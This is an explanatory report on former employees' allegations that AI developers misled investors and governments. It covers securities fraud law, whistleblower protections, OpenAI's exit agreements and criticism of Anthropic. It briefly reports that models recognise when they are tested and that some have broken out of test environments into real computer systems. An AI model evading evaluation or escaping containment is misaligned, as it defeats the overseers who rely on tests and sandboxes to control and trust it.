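# Former employees' allegations about AI labs' dealings with investors and governments, and how such claims are tested

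## The kinds of allegation and what would make them true

Former employees of five large AI developers have accused the companies of misleading investors, regulators or governments. The five are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), Meta (which owns Facebook) and Anthropic (Claude). Some of the accusers signed open letters or talked to reporters. Others filed complaints with regulators, testified under oath or sued over losing their jobs.

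The allegations vary widely. Former OpenAI staff say executives considered getting governments, including China's and Russia's, to bid against one another to fund the company, though OpenAI says nobody took the plan seriously, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. A former Google employee alleges that the company violated its published AI principles by helping an Israeli military contractor analyse drone video, which Google denies, The Washington Post reported in *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges through the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight that a co-founder misdescribed a coding model in 2025 to avoid testing required by European law. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,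 about undisclosed conflicts of interest, citing press reports that the board that dismissed him in 2023 knew too little about his private investments.

In this report, an allegation is a claim that no court, regulator or other official body has yet decided. A finding is a conclusion that such a body reaches after examining evidence. A newspaper investigation, however thorough, does not produce a finding, and neither does a congressional committee's request for documents.

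### What a misled investor has to show

Most securities fraud claims in the United States rest on Rule 10b-5, adopted in 1942 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law on what companies tell investors. The rule forbids misstating a material fact, or omitting one needed to keep other statements from being misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It covers every security, so it applies to a start-up selling shares to a venture fund as well as to a listed company.

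An accuser must identify a specific statement and show that it was false or half true when the company made it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission supports a private claim under SEC Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes an actual statement misleading. A company may therefore have committed this kind of fraud if it falsely told investors that its chief executive had no conflicts of interest, but not if it merely said nothing about the executive's outside holdings. Separate SEC rules require companies that file with the agency to disclose any transaction above $120,000, including a proposed one, in which a director or executive has a material interest. The House committee's letter repeats a press report that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested $375 million of his own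 money. A listed company would have to disclose a deal like that, but OpenAI is private, so the SEC's disclosure requirement does not yet apply to it.

The false statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court described a material fact as one that would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available. For events that may never happen, the Court in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) told judges to weigh the event's probability together with its size. On that test, a one-in-ten chance of losing half of a company's revenue may well be material, while the certain loss of one small customer usually is not. Under SEC staff guidance from 1999, even a small misstatement can be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction. The accuser in the Google complaint likewise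 can't rely on the amount of money involved, because Google puts the contractor's spending on AI products at less than a couple of hundred dollars a month. The accuser has to argue that investors would care about the broken principle itself.

The plaintiff must also prove scienter, which means that the speaker intended to deceive or, in the courts of appeals, was extremely reckless. An executive who repeats a wrong figure in good faith has not committed this fraud. Former employees often matter most here, because they can say who had read which memo before the company made its announcement. Investors' lawyers need such detail early because, under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), a judge will dismiss a private suit unless the inference of scienter is at least as strong as any innocent explanation.

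A private investor must also prove reliance and loss. Courts usually presume reliance for buyers of a widely traded share, on the theory that the market price reflected the lie, but someone who bought into a private funding round must show that the statement influenced the purchase. The investor must also trace the loss to the falsehood. A fund whose private shares have tripled will struggle to show any loss, however dishonest the pitch. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, and under parts of another statute, the Securities Act of 1933, it can win by showing only negligence. The 1933 Act also makes a company liable to investors for a material falsehood in the registration statement for a share offering, without proof of intent.

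Most of what AI companies say about safety and the future falls outside these rules because it is too vague to be false. Judges call it puffery. An investor cannot check a statement such as "We are committed to responsible development", and courts reason that it gives investors no ground for relying on it. In 2017 the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states ruled on a case against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaching the company's code of ethics. The court held that the code was aspirational and that publishing it was not a promise that everyone obeyed it. A pledge not to supply AI for weapons is more definite, but breaking it does not show that it was false when the company made it. The accuser has a stronger case with proof that the company repeated the pledge to investors while knowing that its practice had changed. In 2021, however,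 the same court let investors proceed with claims against Alphabet, Google's parent, over two quarterly reports. Alphabet had said in them that its risk factors had not materially changed, after staff had discovered a flaw exposing users' private data.

Forecasts get similar latitude. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from a forecast of $35 billion for 2026. If 2027 revenue is half that, the shortfall alone will not make the forecast a lie. A plaintiff would need evidence that the people who gave the figure did not believe it, or that they withheld facts that undercut its basis.

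### What counts as misleading a government

No single American offence covers misleading the government, and "misled" in a former employee's account can mean at least four different things.

One kind of allegation is that a lab made a false statement to an official. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully tell a federal body something materially false on a matter within its jurisdiction. The speaker need not be under oath, and the official need not have believed the statement; it is material if it was capable of influencing the decision. But a prosecutor must identify a statement and someone who received it. The paragraph of Kim's complaint that alleges the misdescription names no recipient or document, and a statement to European officials would come under European law. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models that supply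 incorrect or misleading information in answer to its requests. Whether the law required the testing is also open to dispute, since the Act requires formal evaluation only of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that this category begins at 10^25 computing operations used in training.

Falsely claiming payment from the government is a separate wrong under the False Claims Act. A contractor that bills for a model it has certified as tested, knowing that nobody ran the tests, can owe three times the damage plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowing" includes reckless disregard of the truth. The Supreme Court set a demanding standard of materiality in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Under that standard, if an agency keeps paying in full after learning of the breach, that is strong evidence that the breach did not matter to it.

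A company can also break a reporting duty without lying, by failing to file a required report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements to anyone about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban covers some public claims that no investor or official relied on and that previously would have carried no penalty.

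The rest is persuasion, and much of it is lawful. A lobbyist breaks no law by confidently telling a senator, on thin evidence, that regulation will hand the lead to China. Even if the former OpenAI employees describe the bidding plan correctly, the plan was not in itself a fraud, because sellers routinely play buyers off against one another. It could have become one if somebody had invented a rival offer. Dealings with Russia or China might also have violated export controls, but that would be a separate offence that does not depend on anyone having lied.

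### Four questions that need separate answers

An allegation can raise separate questions about whether the event happened, whether it happened as the employee described it, whether it was unlawful, and whether the company punished the employee for reporting it. It is easy to assume that a yes to one of these questions means a yes to all of them.

Larkfield, an invented developer, tells a US agency in writing that an outside laboratory has finished testing whether its new model could help people make biological weapons. Brandt, an engineer on the testing team, complains to the agency that Larkfield cancelled the tests to meet its launch date and then lied about them. Seven weeks later, Larkfield dismisses her.

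The event happened. The test log shows that the outside laboratory ran four of the ten planned sets of tests and then stopped.

Brandt's account was not quite accurate. Emails between the two teams show that the laboratory had lost access to the model through a technical fault, and that Larkfield's own staff ran the other six sets before the launch. Nobody cancelled anything to save time, but the letter's claim about outside testing was still wrong.

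Whether the statement in the letter was unlawful depends on what its writer knew. It was false and would have mattered to the agency, but he committed no crime, because he had copied it from a project plan and did not know that the laboratory had stopped. If Larkfield later discovered the error and a law required it to send a correction, its silence from then on would be a separate breach.

Brandt has the better case on the dismissal. The day after the agency telephoned, her manager wrote to a colleague that she "had to go". Many whistleblower laws protect a report that the employee reasonably believed, even if part of it proves mistaken. A jury could find that her employer dismissed her for making a protected report, which is retaliation.

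The last two answers reverse if whoever wrote the letter knew that the laboratory had stopped, and if Larkfield had put Brandt on a redundancy list a month before she complained to anyone. The letter would then be a crime, and the dismissal would not be retaliation. A verdict on an employee's dismissal, whichever side wins, therefore does not settle whether the conduct she reported was illegal.

### Testing an account

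Brandt had read the test log herself, but she had only heard from a colleague why the tests stopped, and she got the reason wrong. Courts also treat first-hand and second-hand knowledge differently. A witness must speak from personal knowledge, and a judge will often exclude hearsay, which is a second-hand statement offered as proof of what it asserts. An exception that helps former employees a good deal is that, when testifying against a company, they may usually repeat what one of its managers told them about the manager's own work.

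A company's defenders can also speak only to what they know. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified that Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Taylor did not sit on the board that removed Altman, so his testimony bears mainly on what Altman disclosed afterwards.

Messages and notes made at the time of the events carry more weight than memory because people wrote them before the dispute began. The New Yorker, which published the account of OpenAI's bidding plan, says it reviewed documents from the period, as PC Gamer noted, and that gives the account some weight. But records can mislead because each side selects which ones to share. A departing employee copies what seems damning and may never have seen the reply that explained it, and a company chooses what to release in its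 defence. Lawsuits and official investigations can compel both sides to hand over the rest.

Corroboration is support from a source that does not depend on the account it supports, and there is often less of it than the number of headlines suggests. PC Gamer's article about the bidding plan relays The New Yorker's article, so it does not corroborate it. The House Oversight Committee took its account of Altman's investments from Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, which it cites in its letter's footnotes. The letter shows that the committee was concerned enough to ask, but it is not independent evidence for the press reports.

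What a speaker stands to gain or lose affects how closely to check a claim, but seldom settles whether it is true. A plaintiff wants damages. Jack Clark, who described the bidding plan as "a prisoner's dilemma", was well placed to know about it because he was OpenAI's policy director when staff discussed it. He now works for Anthropic, a competitor that gains if OpenAI looks bad. Other accusers risk their shares or future employment by speaking, which makes invention less likely but does not rule out an honest mistake. Executives who issue denials usually have a financial stake too, because they hold shares.

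A company's reply can show which parts of an allegation it disputes. The Washington Post quoted Google as saying that it answered a general question with standard help-desk information. Google thereby conceded the contact but disputed how it was described and how much it mattered, and investigators could check its account against the support ticket and billing records. OpenAI, replying about the bidding plan, said that staff "batted around" ideas at a high level. It too conceded that a discussion took place, but how seriously people meant it is much harder to verify. If a company says only that the claims are baseless, its reply gives outsiders nothing to check.

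### Which developers are listed, and why it matters

The fraud rules apply to both private and listed companies, but a listed company puts far more on the public record. Before selling shares to the public, it files a registration statement, the S-1, with its accounts, its main contracts and the risks it sees. Afterwards it files annual and quarterly reports, and prompt notices of major events. Its chief executive and finance chief must certify the accuracy of the annual and quarterly reports. Anyone can then compare a former employee's claim with a dated statement for which named people are responsible. In May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every three, which would leave fewer statements to compare.

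Four of the five developers are now listed companies or part of one. Google, which trades as Alphabet, went public in 2004, and Meta, then called Facebook, went public in 2012. KQED reported that Musk merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

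Someone who alleges that Anthropic misstated its finances or governance can quote the S-1 it filed for its listing. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the filing gives an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing capacity. It also states that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. For OpenAI, the public has mostly press reports. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said the company's annualised revenue was $50 billion in November, nearly 20% below an internal forecast.

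Even when a company is publicly listed, a court may not test investors' claims against it in public. SpaceX's bylaws send investors' claims under the 1934 Act, including Rule 10b-5 claims, to arbitration and bar class actions, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Arbitration hearings are normally private. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that the provisions may discourage litigation against it and its directors, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) noted. These provisions do not bind the SEC, which can still sue in open court.

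OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), that it had sent the SEC a draft and had not decided on timing. It had planned to list before the end of the year and is now working towards the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report that Exame relayed on 1 December. Four days later the Turkish broadcaster NTV reported in *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) that OpenAI still had no date. The draft is confidential for now, but the SEC requires a company to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. OpenAI's statement would have to include its dealings with companies in which its executives hold a material interest.

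## Open letters, resignations and the agreements that limit them

Many employees sign agreements when they leave a company, and these can discourage them from criticising it publicly. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned, so someone with a serious complaint could have a strong financial reason to keep it private.

### OpenAI's exit terms until 2024

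OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave them a share of the company's future profits. The units vested over several years, meaning employees gradually earned the right to keep them. Because OpenAI was private, employees could usually sell their units only when the company arranged a sale.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI sent departing employees a letter telling them to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The papers included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Leavers also had to keep the agreement secret, and even admitting that it existed broke it, according to the passages of Piper's article quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all of their vested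 equity, probably worth millions of dollars, Futurism reported. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days.

Employers often pay severance in return for a promise like this, but OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and said publicly that he had given up a large sum by refusing. Most people who left could not warn their former colleagues about the terms, because the warning would have been a breach.

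Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and he had not known about it. Vox then published more papers, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* presented them as a sign that he had known. In April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave the holding company managing OpenAI's equity almost unlimited power to take equity back. His signature proves he approved the documents, though he may not have read those passages. The evidence is stronger against Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who also said he had been unaware of the provision, because he had signed the letter requiring departing employees to sign or lose their units. A former employee has since alleged under oath that Altman misled staff about the agreements.

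The threat of losing equity could keep people quiet even if nobody ever lost any. Later in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the terms they had already signed, except where those terms were mutual. Former employees still had to protect confidential information.

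Anthropic has faced similar allegations. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that the company hid non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI. It also alleges that co-founder Sam McCandlish lied about how clear the wording was. In July 2024, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. He conceded that some agreements were unclear about whether the signer could disclose them. Both sides therefore accept that the clauses existed, and anyone with access to the signed agreements could settle the dispute about their wording.

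### The complaint to the SEC

It is usually legal for a company to pay someone not to criticise it in public, but illegal to stop them from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, alleging that OpenAI had broken this law. The letter followed a formal complaint to the SEC. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public on 13 July.

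The letter alleged that OpenAI prohibited employees from talking to the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any right to the rewards that the agency pays for useful tips, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). The whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, went further in its press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) and called the agreements illegal, though this is still an allegation.

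The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened to discipline employees who discussed internal investigations without permission. The SEC said it knew of nobody the form had stopped from coming forward. Private companies must obey the rule too. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower rewards.

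The allegation against OpenAI is therefore unusually easy to test, because investigators would mainly need to read the agreements. Who complained and why would matter little. But the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it does not help an engineer who wants to tell a newspaper that a model is dangerous.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the old agreements and review OpenAI's efforts to correct them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms. That reply does not address whether the earlier agreements broke the rule.

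Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stopping employees from going to regulators, and he later introduced a bill to ban contractual waivers of whistleblower rights. The SEC does not normally confirm or deny its investigations and does not appear to have published any finding on the complaint.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its terms, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were from Google DeepMind. Time reported that six of the thirteen stayed anonymous.

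The signatories argued that AI companies knew much more about the dangers of their systems than they were required to tell governments. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They complained mainly about information that companies could lawfully withhold, and did not accuse any company of making a particular false statement to an investor or official. They asked for four commitments.

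The open letter's signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and stop threatening the vested equity of people who speak out. OpenAI had already withdrawn such terms, and Anthropic says it has removed its own. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made a similar public promise.

The signatories also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee a week earlier, but VentureBeat noted that many of its members already sat on the company's board. OpenAI later opened an anonymous hotline.

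*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described whistleblower protections as a key way to make the industry more transparent. Three months later California passed SB 53, its frontier AI act, which requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass reports on to their directors. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill openly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. The law meets part of the signatories' demand but does not create the independent organisation they wanted.

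The "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets stayed secret. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, distinguished trade secrets, which he defined as information that would help a competitor copy a system, from confidential information, which is much broader and includes internal discussions about safety. Employees have become more outspoken since then. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at the leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI research. Companies have tolerated this criticism, but few have promised to keep doing so.

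The last demand was that companies should not punish someone who publishes confidential information about risks after every other route has failed. No major developer appears to have agreed to this. California's act protects certain reports to officials and within the company, but not disclosures to the press. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments also reduced the number of people the act covers. Even with a promise not to retaliate, people could still dispute why someone lost their job, as with three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

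### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 with a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build the technology first because they trusted no rival to do it as carefully (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

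Much of this is a matter of judgment. No document can settle whether a company is "acting responsibly", which depends on what a responsible company would do in its position. Nor can a document settle how likely AI is to kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed, and put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that this figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement.

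Other parts of Coxon's account can be checked. He said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, both said they share this fear. Marks added that more senior employees were more worried. An anonymous survey of staff could test that claim.

Coxon also said that models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them, a claim that outside researchers can examine. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, so the evidence for those incidents does not depend on Coxon's account.

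He said in Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. This was his most useful statement for judging the company's conduct, but it got much less attention. He expected that the pressure to race would eventually force Anthropic to cut corners. People who have never worked there can assess the reasoning behind that prediction as well as he can.

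Hubinger also agreed only in part. He wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His statement is important evidence because he leads this work. But he wrote that he believed the company was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge that it was acting irresponsibly.

Coxon said very little about investors or governments and did not identify anything false that either company had told them. His central claim even matches what Anthropic later told investors. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

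It would matter more if the company's leaders privately believed the danger was much greater than they admitted. Nate Soares's *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) criticises a television interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone who thinks the risk is 10% might honestly describe it that way, so the remark does not show that Amodei was hiding his real opinion. In the same interview he said that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic, a claim Coxon rejected almost immediately.

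Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders can check whether it ran and published those tests, but companies keep many details of their safeguards secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic's are among the strongest.

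### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it raced to build AI that can improve itself. More than 1,000 people had signed within about a week, according to the center's *AISN #86*.

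The prominent signatories include Nobel laureates, mathematicians, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-founder of xAI, but nobody listed as a former Anthropic employee. They relied largely on public documents, so they did not need inside knowledge. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers made three main charges. A reader can check most of these without trusting the signatories.

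One charge, supported by Anthropic's own statements, is that the company warns about self-improving AI while advertising it to investors. In its SEC filing, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Mint. Anthropic has separately warned that fully automated self-improvement might make it harder for humans to keep control. But investors could read about both the advantage and the danger before they bought shares, so the charge is one of inconsistency rather than lying.

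Another charge is that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling models as they become more dangerous. In the 2023 version, the company promised to stop training or releasing models above certain risk levels until it had the right protections, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). It now says it will consider delaying development if it is ahead of its rivals and believes that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. The new policy also includes public risk reports every three to six months.

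Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, companies with weaker protections would set the pace. That is a reason for the change, but it does not contradict the charge that the promise became weaker. The signatories' claim that Anthropic did this "quietly" is less convincing, because the company published the new policy and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, discussed it with Time.

The organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying against AI safety laws. The record on this is mixed. Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and Anthropic openly supported SB 53 a year later.

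The organisers say that Anthropic has privately argued for federal rules to override state ones. Such a claim would normally be hard to verify, but someone leaked a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the bill would have overridden a significant part of state law.

Mowshowitz also recounts a criticism that comes closer to an allegation of misleading a government. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that description. Investigators could compare the letter with what its writers knew when they sent it. That change alone does not show that the writers meant to mislead anyone, since they may have learned more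 in the meantime.

The statement gives investors a weaker basis for a legal claim than its timing might suggest. A court would probably treat "we are a safe company" as puffery, and the signatories do not identify a more specific falsehood in the prospectus. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) observed that the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to sign. The signatories range from people who want to halt AI development to people who want to speed it up. Some also have competing interests. For example, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin now runs another AI company. His business interests matter less here than they would in a secret account from a rival's employee, because they cannot change the text of a published policy.

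Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026). Ten days later, Nolan quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company was trying to make AI developers compete on safety and remained true to its vision.

In October, Amodei had given a fuller answer to similar criticism from Calvin. He listed decisions that had lost the company money or political support, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Those decisions are good evidence that Anthropic does not simply do whatever is most profitable, but they do not refute the charge that it abandoned its promise to stop.

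### Personal cost and enforced silence

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. His stake could have been valuable, though its size is not public. *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported an estimate that nearly 600 employees each made more than $100 million when the company listed. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which could have given him a reason to attack Anthropic, but he attacked OpenAI as well.

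He is unlikely to have given up the money for a claim he didn't believe, so his sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere. It is not evidence that he was right, because he would have lost the same equity even if he had greatly overestimated the danger. The same is true of Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's papers. Listeners have less reason to worry that such people are lying, but they still need to ask what each of them saw and how well it supports their conclusions.

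The incentives of employees who stay are harder to judge. Hubinger and Marks said things about their employer's technology that might frighten customers, but experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) said warnings about powerful AI can also help a company by attracting investors and giving it influence over regulation. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the same article that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers such as the military use of AI. An employee who warns about extinction is therefore not necessarily speaking against the company's interests.

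Agreements that silence former employees distort the public record by removing criticism, which makes the company look better than it should. If ten people leave because a safety team is short of resources and all ten sign, the public sees ten ordinary departures.

Agreements that silence former employees can also make a company look worse. Suppose one former employee refuses to sign and says that managers cancelled a safety test. A colleague who signed may know that they only postponed it by a week because of poor planning. She cannot easily correct the story, since the true version also criticises the company, so the more alarming account goes unchallenged. Once people learn that a company has been buying silence, they may suspect that every quiet departure hides a scandal. Even sincere praise from former staff becomes hard to believe, because the agreement would have stopped them from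 criticising the company.

People may stay silent even when no agreement requires it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that some organisations privately agreed with the November statement but would not sign it because they feared losing relationships or funding. The Center says that Anthropic's leaders provide nearly all the funding for AI safety work. Hendrycks did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or whether they had other reasons for refusing. The silence of a researcher who left OpenAI in 2022 and has never spoken about it is just as hard to interpret. She may have had no complaint, or one that she could not voice until May 2024 and by then no longer thought worth raising.

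## The laws that protect people who report

An employee who reports wrongdoing can lose legal protection by telling the wrong person. The United States protects whistleblowers at private companies through separate statutes rather than one general law, and each statute covers certain workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. A report that meets a statute's conditions is called a protected disclosure. The same email to a manager can be a protected disclosure under California law but not under federal law. These statutes generally do not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

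### Reports about misled investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron, protects employees of companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it. It also covers subsidiaries whose results appear in such a company's accounts, according to the Labor Department's text of the law, *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. Google and Meta employees have had this protection for years. Staff at xAI gained it when SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Anthropic's staff gained it in November. OpenAI's staff still don't have it, because the confidential draft that OpenAI sent the SEC does not register any shares.

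The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is securities, wire, mail or bank fraud, a breach of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law against defrauding shareholders. They can report to a federal agency, to Congress or to their own supervisor. The Act does not cover a warning that a model is dangerous unless the employee connects the danger to something the company told investors.

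If the company punishes her, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. She has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, she gets her job back, her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No employment contract can waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

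The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more, but only to people who have reported to the SEC. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. An employee can sue for retaliation directly in federal court, normally within six years, and recover double their lost pay. The SEC also pays successful informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, alleged that it dismissed him shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. He had a reasonable argument, because Dodd-Frank protects disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley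 protects, Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, and internal reporters qualified under the SEC's rule. The Court ruled against him unanimously because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission".

Once an employee has reported to the SEC, Dodd-Frank protects her even if the company punishes her for an internal report. Vanatko (2018) noted in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* that about 80% of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had gone to their employers first. If their employers had fired them before they reported to the SEC, they would have had no claim under Dodd-Frank. Since 2018, the safest course has been to write to the SEC before talking to a manager, which takes away the company's chance to correct an honest mistake.

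Dodd-Frank is weaker than Sarbanes-Oxley in one respect. At least two federal appeals courts have held that employers can send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration, so an employee who relies on that law alone may never get a public hearing.

### Reports about fraud on the government

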